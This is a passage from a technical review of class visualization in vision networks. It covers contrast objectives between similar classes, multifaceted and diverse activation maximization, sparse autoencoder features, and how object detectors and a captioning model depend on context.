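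A likely reason is that there are many more ways to lower a rival's score than to draw a hartebeest. A search that can change every pixel may find faint patterns that suppress "impala" without looking like anything. With a generator, the search has to lower the impala's score through more natural changes to the picture, perhaps shorter horns. But most of these reports judge how good the pictures look. They don't count how often a rival class outscores the target under each objective, which is the problem in the antelope example and would be easy to measure.

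*Synthesizing the preferred inputs* mentions a preliminary trial in which Nguyen and colleagues maximized softmax probabilities and got distinctive patterns for the two elephants, but they didn't show the images and said that interpreting them needed more work. There is also some evidence from photographs that the softmax separates similar classes. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) maps which parts of a given photograph count for or against a class. For a photograph of an elephant, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant, and their maps looked very similar before the softmax and rather different after it. An image prior can't explain this difference, because the photograph stayed the same. The features that the elephant classes share evidently dominate their raw scores.

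### Maximizing one antelope while minimizing the other

A more direct remedy is to choose the rival by hand. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues propose synthesizing an image that maximizes "impala" while minimizing "hartebeest", in order to study how the network distinguishes them. They don't show a result. With the hartebeest as the target, the quantity to maximize is

s_H − γ s_I

where γ sets how strongly the impala counts. For γ = 1 the gradient is g_H − g_I, the same direction as the log-softmax gradient when only these two classes are in contention.

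Under the log-softmax, the impala's influence on the search shrinks as its probability falls, and other classes gain influence if their scores approach the hartebeest's. With a fixed γ, the search keeps lowering the impala's score long after it has fallen well below the hartebeest's, and the other 998 classes have no influence.

In the table, the hartebeest score for γ = 1 is almost ten points higher than the impala score, but the image has less antelope body than an average photograph, and the classifier gives "hartebeest" a probability of only 0.0004. The image shows a long face without the rest of the animal, so we can learn something from it about how the two classes differ, but very little about hartebeests. For γ = ½, some of the body reappears and the probability is 0.92. The right value of γ depends on the classifier and the pair of classes, so researchers who use this method should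 report the finished image's scores with it.

Nguyen and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to maximize two classes at once. If they simply added the scores, the class that was easier to activate often dominated the image. A search for "bell pepper" and "candle" could produce a bell pepper and no candle. They solved this by subtracting a penalty for the distance between the two activations. A contrast between two antelopes can't use that penalty, because it is meant to drive the scores apart. But the search still follows the easiest route, which may be to suppress the impala score rather than draw a hartebeest.

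A contrast image may also reflect differences in background, not just between the animals. If most hartebeest photos showed open grassland and most impala photos showed trees, grass would help to tell the classes apart, and a contrast image might contain more of it than a raw-score image.

### Features that no other class claims

Competition between classes can remove a feature from an image only if that feature is evidence for another class. Long horns disappear from the hartebeest image because they raise the "impala" score. ImageNet has no "arm" class, so an arm is not the main evidence for any competing class, and the log-softmax does little to remove the arm from the dumbbell image.

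What happens to the arm depends on the closest rival. Suppose "dumbbell" has a probability of 0.6 and an arm weight of 1.8, and one rival has the remaining 0.4. The log-softmax then changes the amount of arm in proportion to

0.4 × (1.8 − the rival's arm weight).

If the rival is "teapot", with an arm weight of zero, the result is 0.72 and the search adds more of the arm. If the rival is a "barbell" class with the same arm weight as "dumbbell", the result is zero, so the classifier favors neither adding nor removing the arm, though the image prior may still add one. The classifier would favor removing the arm only if the rival had a larger arm weight than "dumbbell". For example, if ImageNet had an "arm" class with a weight of 6, the result would be −1.68.

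An "arm" class could also change the raw-score picture, because training on its photographs would make the classifier less likely to label any arm a "dumbbell". In one experiment, changing the labels did change the images. Nguyen and colleagues took five ImageNet classes, among them "hartebeest" and "school bus", and moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into new classes. These made up only 6 per cent of the hartebeest photographs and 2 per cent of the school bus photographs. They then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. Its images for the new classes showed standard views, such as an entire school bus with wheels and windows, which images for the original classes had not shown. The researchers also adjusted the number of photographs in the split classes, and each class now contained different photographs, so it is unclear how much of the change came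 from competition.

### Tissues and cancers that look alike

Similar classes are common in medical images, and the differences between them can matter to a diagnosis. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested whether pathologists could recognize class visualizations of tissue under the microscope. Their classifier was UNI, a vision transformer pretrained on pathology images, with a final linear layer that they trained. One version distinguished nine kinds of tissue from colorectal cancer slides, such as fat, smooth muscle, mucus and tumour. Another distinguished eleven types of cancer, with separate classes for colon and rectum.

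Gustav and colleagues started from random images, searched in Fourier coordinates for 8,192 steps and maximized the raw class score, which gave the most coherent and recognizable results. They then had four pathologists, one of them board-certified, independently label real scans and synthesized images, with the option of marking an image as uncertain. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

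For the nine tissues, kappa fell from 0.75 on real scans to 0.31 on class visualizations. The pathologists could still recognize fat, lymphocytes, normal mucosa and tumour fairly consistently. They had more trouble with smooth muscle and the connective tissue around a tumour, which both stain pink and contain spindle-shaped cells. The cancers were harder to identify, and the images for adenocarcinomas of the colon, rectum, lung and prostate all showed similar glands. Grouping the adenocarcinomas improved performance, but it remained below that for the nine tissues.

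Shared features don't easily explain some of the mistakes. The pathologists repeatedly labelled breast cancer images as kidney cancer and lymphoma images as sarcoma. Gustav and colleagues describe the sarcoma images as bundles of spindle-shaped cells and the lymphoma images as sheets of large round-cell tissue with prominent nuclei, and these patterns are not obviously similar. The synthesized images may just have been hard to read in these cases.

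Gustav and colleagues attribute the ambiguity mainly to the tissue itself. They also made images that reproduce averages of the network's internal activations, and in these images classes overlapped more where experts agreed less about real scans. The tissue plausibly explains part of the result, but the choice of the raw score could explain another part. The eleven-class model was 86 per cent accurate. If the classes were of equal size, a classifier that guessed among the four glandular cancers and got the other seven classes right would reach only 73 per cent. The classes may well have differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model used some differences among these cancers that the pathologists couldn't see in its images.

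The pathologists' labels also depend on what people can recognize, which may not match what the classifier recognizes. An image for lung adenocarcinoma might look like any other gland to a pathologist and still score far higher for "lung" than for "colon". Gustav and colleagues could separate these explanations by checking the rival scores on their existing images, then making new images that maximize the log-softmax or contrast one adenocarcinoma with another. Colon and rectum would be the hardest pair, since those labels record where a tumour grew and the tissue itself may differ little.

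## Grocery stores: several kinds of image merged into one

ImageNet's "grocery store" class contains several kinds of photograph, called facets. Some show only rows of apples or artichokes, some show a cashier, and some show the shop front from the car park. The classifier has a single output for the class, which has to be high for all of them. A search for an image with a high "grocery store" score doesn't specify a facet, so the resulting image may show fruit in one part and a shop front in another, at scales and angles that no photograph combines.

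In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues had already remarked that a single synthesized picture captured different aspects of a class. Wei, Zhou and colleagues studied the variation within a class directly in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015). They pointed out that "orange" and "pool table" each cover very different styles of object, which a network still labels correctly. They clustered the network's activations and made an image for each cluster, but showed only two facets per class.

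### When one search merges two facets

Whether a search merges facets depends partly on how the classifier combines its evidence. Let p ≥ 0 be the amount of produce in an image and f ≥ 0 the amount of shop front. Suppose one classifier computes its "grocery store" score as 3p + 3f, and another as 3|p − f|. A network can compute the second formula with two hidden units, one for produce without a shop front and one for a shop front without produce. Both classifiers score a photograph of produce alone, (p, f) = (3, 0), and one of a shop front alone, (0, 3), as 9. If no training photograph shows both, the training data give no reason to prefer either formula.

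But the two classifiers produce different pictures. With the norm penalty ½(p² + f²), the additive classifier has one maximum, at (3, 3), so every search ends at this mixture of produce and shop front. The second classifier gives the mixture a score of zero and has two maxima, (3, 0) and (0, 3). A search that starts with slightly more produce than shop front ends with produce alone.

A merged picture can therefore accurately reflect the classifier, which may add up evidence from scenes that never occur together. A better starting image can separate the facets only if the score has separate maxima, or if the search stops before it reaches a maximum they share. In real images, facets can also merge by position. The early filters of a convolutional network respond to small regions, so the left side of a picture can become produce while the right side becomes a shop front.

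### One search for each kind of photograph

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) guessed that a search would produce an image of a single facet if it started from the average of photographs showing that facet. Their method, which they tested on CaffeNet, has six steps.

1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class.
2. Run each photograph through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the layer just below the class scores.
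3. Compress these 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Then place the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Divide the points into ten clusters with k-means, which alternately assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres and moves each centre to the average of its points.
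5. For each cluster, take the 15 photographs nearest the centre and average them pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximization from this blurry average, with the usual smoothing and random shifts.

All ten searches maximize the same raw class score and differ only in where they start. Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging 15 photographs worked better than averaging 1, 50, 100 or 200.

For "grocery store", the method produced separate images of rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For "movie theater", it produced rows of seats facing a stage, and the outside of the building by day and by night. For "bow tie", it produced a tie on a white background, one or two people wearing ties, and cats wearing them.

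The classifier's top label was "custard apple" for one grocery image and "fig" for another, with "grocery store" second for both. One reason, as with the two antelopes, is that the raw score doesn't penalize a rival class. Another is that the training labels are ambiguous. Many photographs in the "grocery store" class show only fruit, so an image of nothing but fruit fairly represents part of the class, though Nguyen and colleagues concede that these photographs arguably belong in the fruit classes.

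Nguyen and colleagues judged the results by eye and hand-picked many of the examples. Their comparison with earlier methods is fairer, because they used classes for which earlier papers had already published images. They found their own images more recognizable, with more natural colours and more coherent scenes, but acknowledged that this was subjective. Olah and colleagues wrote in *Feature Visualization* that the approach had "limited success".

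The number of facets is also a choice, since k-means set to ten clusters returns ten whether a class has three kinds of photograph or thirty. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how to find the true number. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argues that clustering a network's features can't define this number, because deep networks map most images of a concept into a single direction. The paper instead measures how diverse each concept is, and finds very high diversity for some man-made objects and relatively little for birds.

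### What the starting image contributes

An average of 15 photographs contains information about scenes, which a blur or a norm penalty does not. For "milk can", Nguyen and colleagues used a version of the search that favours the centre of the picture, and it produced a single can with no setting. When they started the same search from an average image with a blurry brown surface, it produced a milk can on a table. The classifier was the same both times, so the table depended on the starting image, though the classifier's gradient must have helped turn the brown blur into a table.

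Nguyen and colleagues conclude from their coherent images that classifiers learn the global structure and context of objects. Some of the structure in those images came from the averaged photographs, so the images are weaker evidence for that conclusion.

But the starting image doesn't fully determine the result. In one cluster of high-scoring photographs for the "ostrich" class, most showed wild dogs, cows and giraffes, yet a search starting from their average still produced ostriches. Searches for "bell pepper" that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with the class, or that whole peppers are so common that most searches lead to them.

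Other searches started from blends of two photographs from different clusters, mixed in varying proportions. Most of these searches produced one facet or the other rather than a hybrid. For ostriches, the result was either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain. In these cases the score behaves more like 3|p − f| than 3p + 3f, at least when the starting image already has the layout of a photograph.

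One of these experiments, for the class "fishing reel", also produced an extra object. One of its two photographs showed a fisherman against water and sky, and the other showed a fish on grass. In the images with fish, the search added more fish to the one from the starting photograph, but no reels. The added fish probably came from the classifier.

### Pushing the images apart

Olah and colleagues proposed a way to get varied images without any photographs. They optimize several images together and add a diversity term that rewards them for differing. In the version they used, each image a has a table of numbers G_a, called a Gram matrix, with the entries

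G_ij = Σ r_i(x, y) r_j(x, y),

where r_i(x, y) is the response of filter i at position (x, y) in a chosen layer, and the sum runs over all positions. The entry is large if the two filters respond strongly in the same places, wherever those places are in the image. The diversity term is

C = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b),

summed over all pairs of different images, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written out as one long vector. It is 1 when the tables are proportional, so images with the same textures cost the most. The search maximizes the unit's activation in every image plus this term.

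A diverse set of images can correct a wrong impression given by a single one. For one hidden unit of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, a single optimized image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. Adding the diversity term produced some images without eyes and one with upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

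Olah and colleagues also report a serious drawback, which is that the pressure to differ can make unrelated things such as eyes appear. The reason is visible in the condition for a maximum. If h is the unit's activation and μ is the weight on the diversity term, the search stops changing an image when

∇h + μ∇C = 0.

An eye can therefore stay in the picture even if it slightly lowers the activation, as long as it makes the picture different enough from the others. The extra object then comes from the objective, and needn't be associated with the unit in either the training data or the classifier. The absence of an object is more informative, because if an image without eyes activates the unit strongly, eyes aren't necessary for strong activation.

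The differences can also be unnatural. Another unit responded to many kinds of ball, but the images didn't clearly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls. Olah and colleagues note that methods based on photographs can split such groups more naturally, though they may reveal less about how the network behaves on other data.

### Facets, contextual objects and polysemantic units

A picture that contains several things may show facets of one class, a contextual object, or the effect of a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things. In the "fishing reel" class, a close-up of a reel and a view of people fishing at sea are facets, since photographs of both carry that label. A fish next to a reel is a contextual object, and a photograph of the fish alone would normally belong to another class.

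Olah and colleagues give unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e as an example of a polysemantic unit. With the diversity term, its images show cats, foxes and car bodies. No ordinary concept includes all three, though cats and foxes could count as facets of "furry animal face". Context is an unlikely explanation, because cars don't usually appear next to foxes in photographs.

Class outputs are less prone to this than hidden units, because training gives each output one label. But class scores depend on the hidden units. If unit 55 has a positive weight for the cat class, patterns from car bodies can raise the "cat" score, and activation maximization may add some of them to the image. The image would then contain car parts even if no training photograph showed a cat near a car. Other units may cancel the effect, so it would be necessary to check whether the car patterns raise the complete score.

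Photographs of each thing on its own help to distinguish facets, contextual objects and polysemantic units. If the things are facets, each activates the unit and a common description fits them all. A contextual object on its own usually activates the unit much less than the target does, although the difference may be less clear if the classifier relies heavily on context. If the unit is polysemantic, each thing activates it strongly, but no common description fits them all.

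That last judgement is hard to make. For example, the optimized image for one hidden unit in CaffeNet looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. Whales and sharks also activated the unit, so Nguyen and colleagues first suggested that it detects "something underwater". But bells, human faces and trucks activated it too, and searches from very different starting images all ended in something like a turtle with goggles. Heat maps highlighted curved outlines in many of the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't determine whether the unit mixes unrelated concepts or detects a single shape that resembles goggles.

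### Splitting mixtures with sparse autoencoders

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across many units. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small additional network that takes the activations x of one layer and rewrites them as

x ≈ b + Σ z_j d_j,

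where each d_j is a learned direction, z_j is the strength of feature j in the current image, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than units. In the original version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term keeps most of the strengths at zero, so each image uses only a few features. Activation maximization can then target z_j in place of a unit or a class score.

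Flovik (2025) did this in *SALVE* for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, after fine-tuning it on ten ImageNet classes. Starting from random noise, the search for a "golf ball" feature produced first circular shapes and then the ball's dimpled texture. In a photograph of a golf ball, two weaker features marked parts of the club, so the autoencoder had represented the club separately from the ball. The activity of these two features shows that the club was present, but not that the classifier used it to identify the ball.

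Flovik changed the weights of the classifier's last layer to find out which features it used. One feature responded to tower shapes in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing this feature lowered the accuracy for petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, and strengthening it raised the accuracy for petrol pumps. Flovik concludes that the classifier relies on the feature to recognise older, column-shaped pumps, but can identify churches by other features, such as stained glass.

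As a side effect, suppressing the tower feature slightly raised the accuracy for chain saws, which Flovik attributes to a spurious negative correlation that the model had learned. However, the edit rescales the weight on every activation that the feature contributes to, and other features may use the same activations. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, classes shared more features and the edits had larger side effects.

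Sparse features can be polysemantic too. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a classifier of aircraft types. Several features matched recognizable aircraft structures, but Sharma reports that the features were still somewhat polysemantic and located things only coarsely.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of splitting the units of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Its coherence score measures how similar the network's own representations are for the images that most activate a feature. The paper also replaces the network's activations with each method's reconstruction and measures how accurately images can still be classified from the result.

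| Features | Coherence score | Classification accuracy (%) | Variation reconstructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Original type of sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 50.6 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3 | 100 |

The original type of autoencoder produced features that were less coherent than the units it was supposed to split. Newer types improved coherence but lost some accuracy, because their reconstructions leave out part of the signal.

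DUNE, developed by Bağcı and colleagues, avoids the loss by dividing a unit's incoming weights. It collects the image regions that activate the unit most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation. It then groups regions with similar contributions and creates a subunit for each group. For a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, one subunit would receive most of the connections that contribute to the response to dogs. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their activations add up to the original activation.

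The coherence score depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity, but three vision-language models that judged the images also ranked DUNE second among the twelve sets of features. One limit of the method is that different units may yield subunits for the same concept. Another is that the subunits are active for most images, sometimes with negative values. The grouping also doesn't distinguish facets of one concept from unrelated concepts. It would split a unit for rows of produce and shop fronts just as it splits one for dogs and violins, so a person would have to decide whether the parts belong together.

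### Whether the sparse features are real

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features occurred more often than others, to a realistic degree, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

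They then trained autoencoders on language models while holding some components at or near random values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. The experiment doesn't cover image classifiers, but it gives a reason to distrust similar scores for them until someone runs the same comparison.

Training repeatedly on the same activations can also produce different features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that this needn't be a failure. If a concept varies continuously, its activations may lie on a curved surface, which different sets of directions can cover equally well. Each feature would then describe only part of the surface, and someone inspecting it alone could misread its meaning.

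Even a stable feature has to be interpreted, and researchers usually do this by looking at the photographs that activate it most. But properties that occur together, like the bird and the branch, are hard to separate in photographs. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), therefore give the vision network a blank white image, increase the activation of one feature inside it and have a language model describe the result.

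In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) turn a feature up or down in a real photograph's representation and convert the result back into an image. Based on the photographs that activated it, one bird feature could have been responding to pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which is evidence that it responds to colour.

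In a test of such explanations, a language model predicted which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. On a dataset of North American birds, with features from the vision transformer DINOv3, accuracy was 73.0 per cent when the language model was given photographs with high and low activations, and 74.8 per cent when it was also given the altered images. Adding the altered images raised accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, but slightly lowered it for DINOv3 on ImageNet.

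The control is also inexact. Features of the whole image changed in the intended direction in 87.0 per cent of cases, and features of single image patches in only 64.4 per cent. Gu and colleagues attribute the errors to limitations in both the autoencoder and the decoder that makes the images, so an unexpected object in an altered image could come from either.

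## Contextual objects in detectors and a captioning model

Most of the evidence about extra objects in class visualizations comes from people looking at a few pictures. Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, applied activation maximization to object detectors, which name and locate the objects in an image. They then ran the same detectors on the resulting pictures to list and count the objects in them.

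### What a detector computes

A classifier produces one set of class scores for the whole image, while a detector produces a list of objects, each with a category, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a box. Many detectors start from anchors, which are preset boxes of various sizes spread across the image. For each anchor, the network computes a probability for every category and a correction that moves and resizes the box to fit the object. A final step discards low-confidence boxes and those that duplicate a higher-confidence box.

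Cao and Johnson used detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labels for 80 object categories. One detector, RetinaNet, scores all its anchors in a single pass. Another, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region with a second network.

The final step blocks the gradient, so Cao and Johnson needed a workaround to make an image of a whole scene. They repeatedly computed the smallest change to the network's raw outputs that would produce the desired list of objects, and adjusted the image to bring its outputs closer to that target. To study context, they used a simpler search that maximized the probability of one category at one anchor. It did not constrain the corrected box or any other anchor, so the rest of the image could contain anything.

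### A thousand images per category

Other objects still appeared: broccoli near the carrot, a bed and a couch below the dog and the cat, and a potted plant near the couch. The objective contained only the carrot's probability at one anchor, so it did not reward making the broccoli recognizable as broccoli. The only image constraints were a blur, a total variation penalty and a norm penalty, so these objects are much more likely to come from the network's gradient than from the image prior.

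For each category, Cao and Johnson then made 1,000 images with the same anchor and different random starts. They ran the detector on every image and recorded the other categories it found with a confidence above 0.5, counting each category once per image. Surfboards appeared near most people. Surfboards and boats tended to be below the person, and birds and umbrellas above. Cao and Johnson suggest that left-right preferences, such as birds to the right of people, may reflect how photographers compose their pictures.

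These counts are much better evidence than the handful of dumbbell images, but the same detector made the images and checked them. Another network may not detect a surfboard in a patch that RetinaNet labels "surfboard". Cao and Johnson measured this effect in their images of whole scenes, using average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the right objects and penalizes false detections. Images made with RetinaNet scored 91.6 when RetinaNet checked them and 59.4 when Faster R-CNN did. A second detector could check the surfboards in the same way.

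### People near beds, but few beds near people

People appeared in more than 20 per cent of the images for "bed", but beds rarely appeared in the images for "person". The number of training photographs that show both is the same for either category, so it can't explain the difference alone, but the proportion of each category's photographs that show both can differ. If 10,000 training photographs show a person, 500 show a bed and 150 show both, then people are in 30 per cent of the bed photographs, while beds are in only 1.5 per cent of the photographs of people.

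The surfboards in the person images don't match these proportions, since most photographs of people, in COCO or elsewhere, contain no surfboard. But a surfboard is strong evidence for a person, because people photograph surfboards mostly when somebody is holding or riding one. So the bed images seem to follow how often photographs of the target also contain the context object, while the person images seem to follow how often photographs of the context object also contain the target. The detector may also recognize a rough human shape more readily than a rough bed, having seen many more people in training. One can't infer the co-occurrence rates in the training data from such counts, and a finding about people near beds doesn't apply to beds near people.

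### Small objects and large ones

Cao and Johnson repeated the search with anchors of five sizes, from 32 to 512 pixels across. At the two smallest sizes, the objects had clear overall shapes. Dogs appeared near people, and cars appeared on roads or next to houses. Images at the middle size still had some context, such as a car behind a motorcycle. The largest images had little coherent context and broke up into disconnected parts and textures.

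They concluded that detectors rely on shape and context for small objects and on texture for large ones. They tested the texture claim by replacing the texture of objects in real photographs without changing the background, and the detectors' confidence fell much more for large objects. They didn't run a similar test for context. Detectors plausibly need more context to recognize an object that is only a few blurry pixels, but a large anchor also leaves less of the image free for anything else to appear in.

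The same gap affects Cao and Johnson's main conclusion. The images are evidence that the detectors had learned which objects go together. From this, they infer that detectors also use this knowledge to recognize objects in photographs, and they qualify the inference with the words "it seems likely".

### Taking the context out of photographs

Nemes and Jordan (2018) had already run a suitable test in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*. They took 5,000 COCO photographs and made 80 altered copies of the set, each with all the objects of one category painted grey. They measured how much of a detector's original average precision remained for the other categories. Some of the results for Faster R-CNN and YOLO, a faster one-stage detector, follow.

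| Object to detect | Objects painted grey | Accuracy kept, Faster R-CNN (%) | Accuracy kept, YOLO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard | People | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Toothbrush | People | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| Cell phone | People | 65.2 | 78.0 |
| Knife | Dining tables | 76.6 | 62.7 |
| Frisbee | People | 84.4 | 74.1 |
| Cat | Beds | 101.1 | 102.6 |

Both detectors were much worse at finding snowboards and toothbrushes without people. Surfboard detection also depended on people, and Faster R-CNN kept 82.4 per cent of its accuracy without them. The result for cell phones makes it more plausible that a network could use the hand in the synthesized phone image, though a different network produced that image.

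But most of the categories that the detectors found most accurately, such as bears, buses and trains, hardly depended on any other category. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (2017) also found that co-occurring objects could improve detection a lot in some cases and not at all in others. The sensitive categories are mostly small or thin objects, which fits the idea that small objects need more context.

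The most useful comparison is the cat, because Cao and Johnson's images put a bed below it, yet greying out the beds in photographs slightly improved the accuracy for cats. The networks were not identical, and the average includes many cats that were nowhere near a bed. Still, the result suggests that a contextual object in a visualization may not help with ordinary photographs. The test is of little use for surfboards near people, since most photographs of people have no surfboard to grey out.

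Painting an object grey also leaves its outline visible. Painting the snowboards grey reduced Faster R-CNN's snowboard accuracy by less than 9 per cent, so a grey shape next to a person was often enough for a detection. A grey human outline may likewise still have worked as context, in which case the table understates the dependence on people. Some of the percentages are also unstable because the accuracy before painting was so low. YOLO's original average precision for toothbrushes, for example, was only 6 out of 100.

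### Familiar scenes are not always easier

More recent detectors also depend on an object's surroundings. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut single objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The five detectors they tested missed 90 to 227 per cent more objects as a result. Most of these misses happened because the detector proposed no box for the object. When it did propose one, its confidence changed little.

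Some of that increase could come from the pasting, so the researchers also sorted the objects in unaltered photographs into five groups by how strongly the object's category is associated with the type of scene. Pizza, for example, is strongly associated with a pizzeria but not with a Zen garden. All five detectors did best in the middle group, where object and scene occur together about as often as expected by chance. Compared with that group, they missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the least typical scenes and 8 to 23 per cent more in the most typical ones.

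The most typical scenes were not the easiest, although they should have been if familiar surroundings simply added to an object's score. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about lighting, scale, arrangement and similar features, which even a typical scene can fail to meet. For the unaltered photographs, another possible explanation is that typical scenes are more crowded. A knife in a kitchen probably has more clutter around it than a knife on a lawn.

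They also retrained one detector with about 11,000 altered images added to its training data, some with new backgrounds and others with objects moved, rotated or resized. On ordinary photographs, the retrained versions missed 9 to 21 per cent fewer objects. This suggests that much of the dependence on context comes from the training photographs, and that researchers can reduce it without making the detector worse.

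### A branch without a bird

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe searching for images that would make a captioning model write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images they found contained the extra objects, branches and trees, but no birds.

The captioning model, called LRCN, writes a sentence one word at a time. If x is the image and w₁, w₂ and so on are the words, the logarithm of the sentence's probability is

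log p(sentence | x) = Σ log p(w_t | x, w₁, …, w_{t−1}).

Each word's probability depends on the image and on the words before it. An image can therefore give the whole sentence a high probability without showing everything the sentence mentions, if what it shows makes the remaining words likely.

Nguyen and colleagues used an image generator trained on ImageNet, so the branches could have come partly from the generator. The generator is a less likely cause of the missing bird, because ImageNet includes dozens of bird species and the generator should have been able to draw one. The search may instead have found a faint pattern in the leaves that the captioning model treated as a bird. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* reports that the same model is easily fooled, and that some images unrecognizable to people gave high-scoring captions. It also suggests that the gradients from 10 to 15 words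 may conflict, which would make it harder to draw everything the sentence mentions.

The researchers then tested the model on a real COCO photograph of a bird on a branch, which it captioned correctly. When they removed the bird with Photoshop, the caption still named a bird. No search had adjusted the photograph's pixels to produce that word, so a hidden pattern created by such a search can't explain the caption. The result supported the suspicion, based on the synthesized images, that branches were enough to produce the word "bird".

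Nemes and Jordan removed the context and checked whether the detector could still find the object, whereas Nguyen and colleagues removed the object and checked whether the context was enough to produce its name. The latter result doesn't show whether the model would miss a bird on a lawn.

The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one model, a few synthesized images and one published example of an edited photograph. The survey doesn't report the probability of "bird" before and after the edit. That probability could have fallen a lot without changing the caption. The editing might also have left traces of the bird. Unedited photographs of branches without birds would be a good control.

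### Whether the words or the image suggested the bird

Nguyen and colleagues say that the bias may lie in either the language model or the image model. A language model trained on many captions may have learned that birds and branches go together, whatever the image shows. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that such errors are common. They tested a version of LRCN with a newer image network, and 17.7 per cent of its captions named an object that was not in the photograph, the highest rate among the captioning models they compared.

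To look for the cause, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict each word from the preceding words alone. They then removed parts of a captioning model step by step. The versions that named more absent objects made mistakes closer to those of the words-only model. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also attributes captioning models' false mentions of surfboards, frisbees and kites to a strong language prior. In newer systems, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports higher co-occurrence scores for captions that name absent objects.

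Rohrbach and colleagues found that objects absent from the image tended to come late in the caption, at about the sixth word of nine, where earlier words could have suggested them. "Bird" comes unusually early, as the second word of its sentence, and "A" does little to suggest it. The image probably contributed to the choice of "bird", unless the model compared whole sentences and chose this one because the complete phrase is so common.

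The image network could be responsible for the bird. In the version that *Plug & Play Generative Networks* describes, LRCN receives AlexNet's 1,000 class probabilities rather than the pixels. ImageNet has no class for branches, so AlexNet may give a bare branch a high probability for some bird that often perches on one. Naming a bird would then be a reasonable output for the language part. Checking AlexNet's bird probabilities for the edited photograph would help to decide. If they are still high, the image network supplied the bird. If they have dropped to almost zero and the caption still names a bird, the association lies in the language part.

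## Landmarks, buildings and the recognition of places

Some classifiers learn to name scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, instead of objects. A scene consists largely of the objects in it, so a bed is proper evidence for the class "bedroom", though it would be a contextual object in a picture made for "cat". Whether a building or landmark in a class visualization is an error therefore depends on what the class was supposed to cover.

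### Object detectors inside a scene classifier

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) compared two networks with the same design, similar to AlexNet. One had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The other had learned 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million photographs, which were labeled with their scene but not with the objects in them, such as beds or lamps.

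To find out what a hidden unit responded to, Zhou and colleagues first measured how much of an image affected it. They took the photographs that activated the unit most, covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 positions in each one, and recorded how the activation changed. The results for the scene network, as widths in pixels, were:

| Convolutional stage | Region that could affect a unit | Region that did affect it, on average |
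|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 195 | 72.0 |

Even in the last stage, a unit typically responded to about a third of the image's width, which is enough to cover a lamp or a house front but usually not a whole scene.

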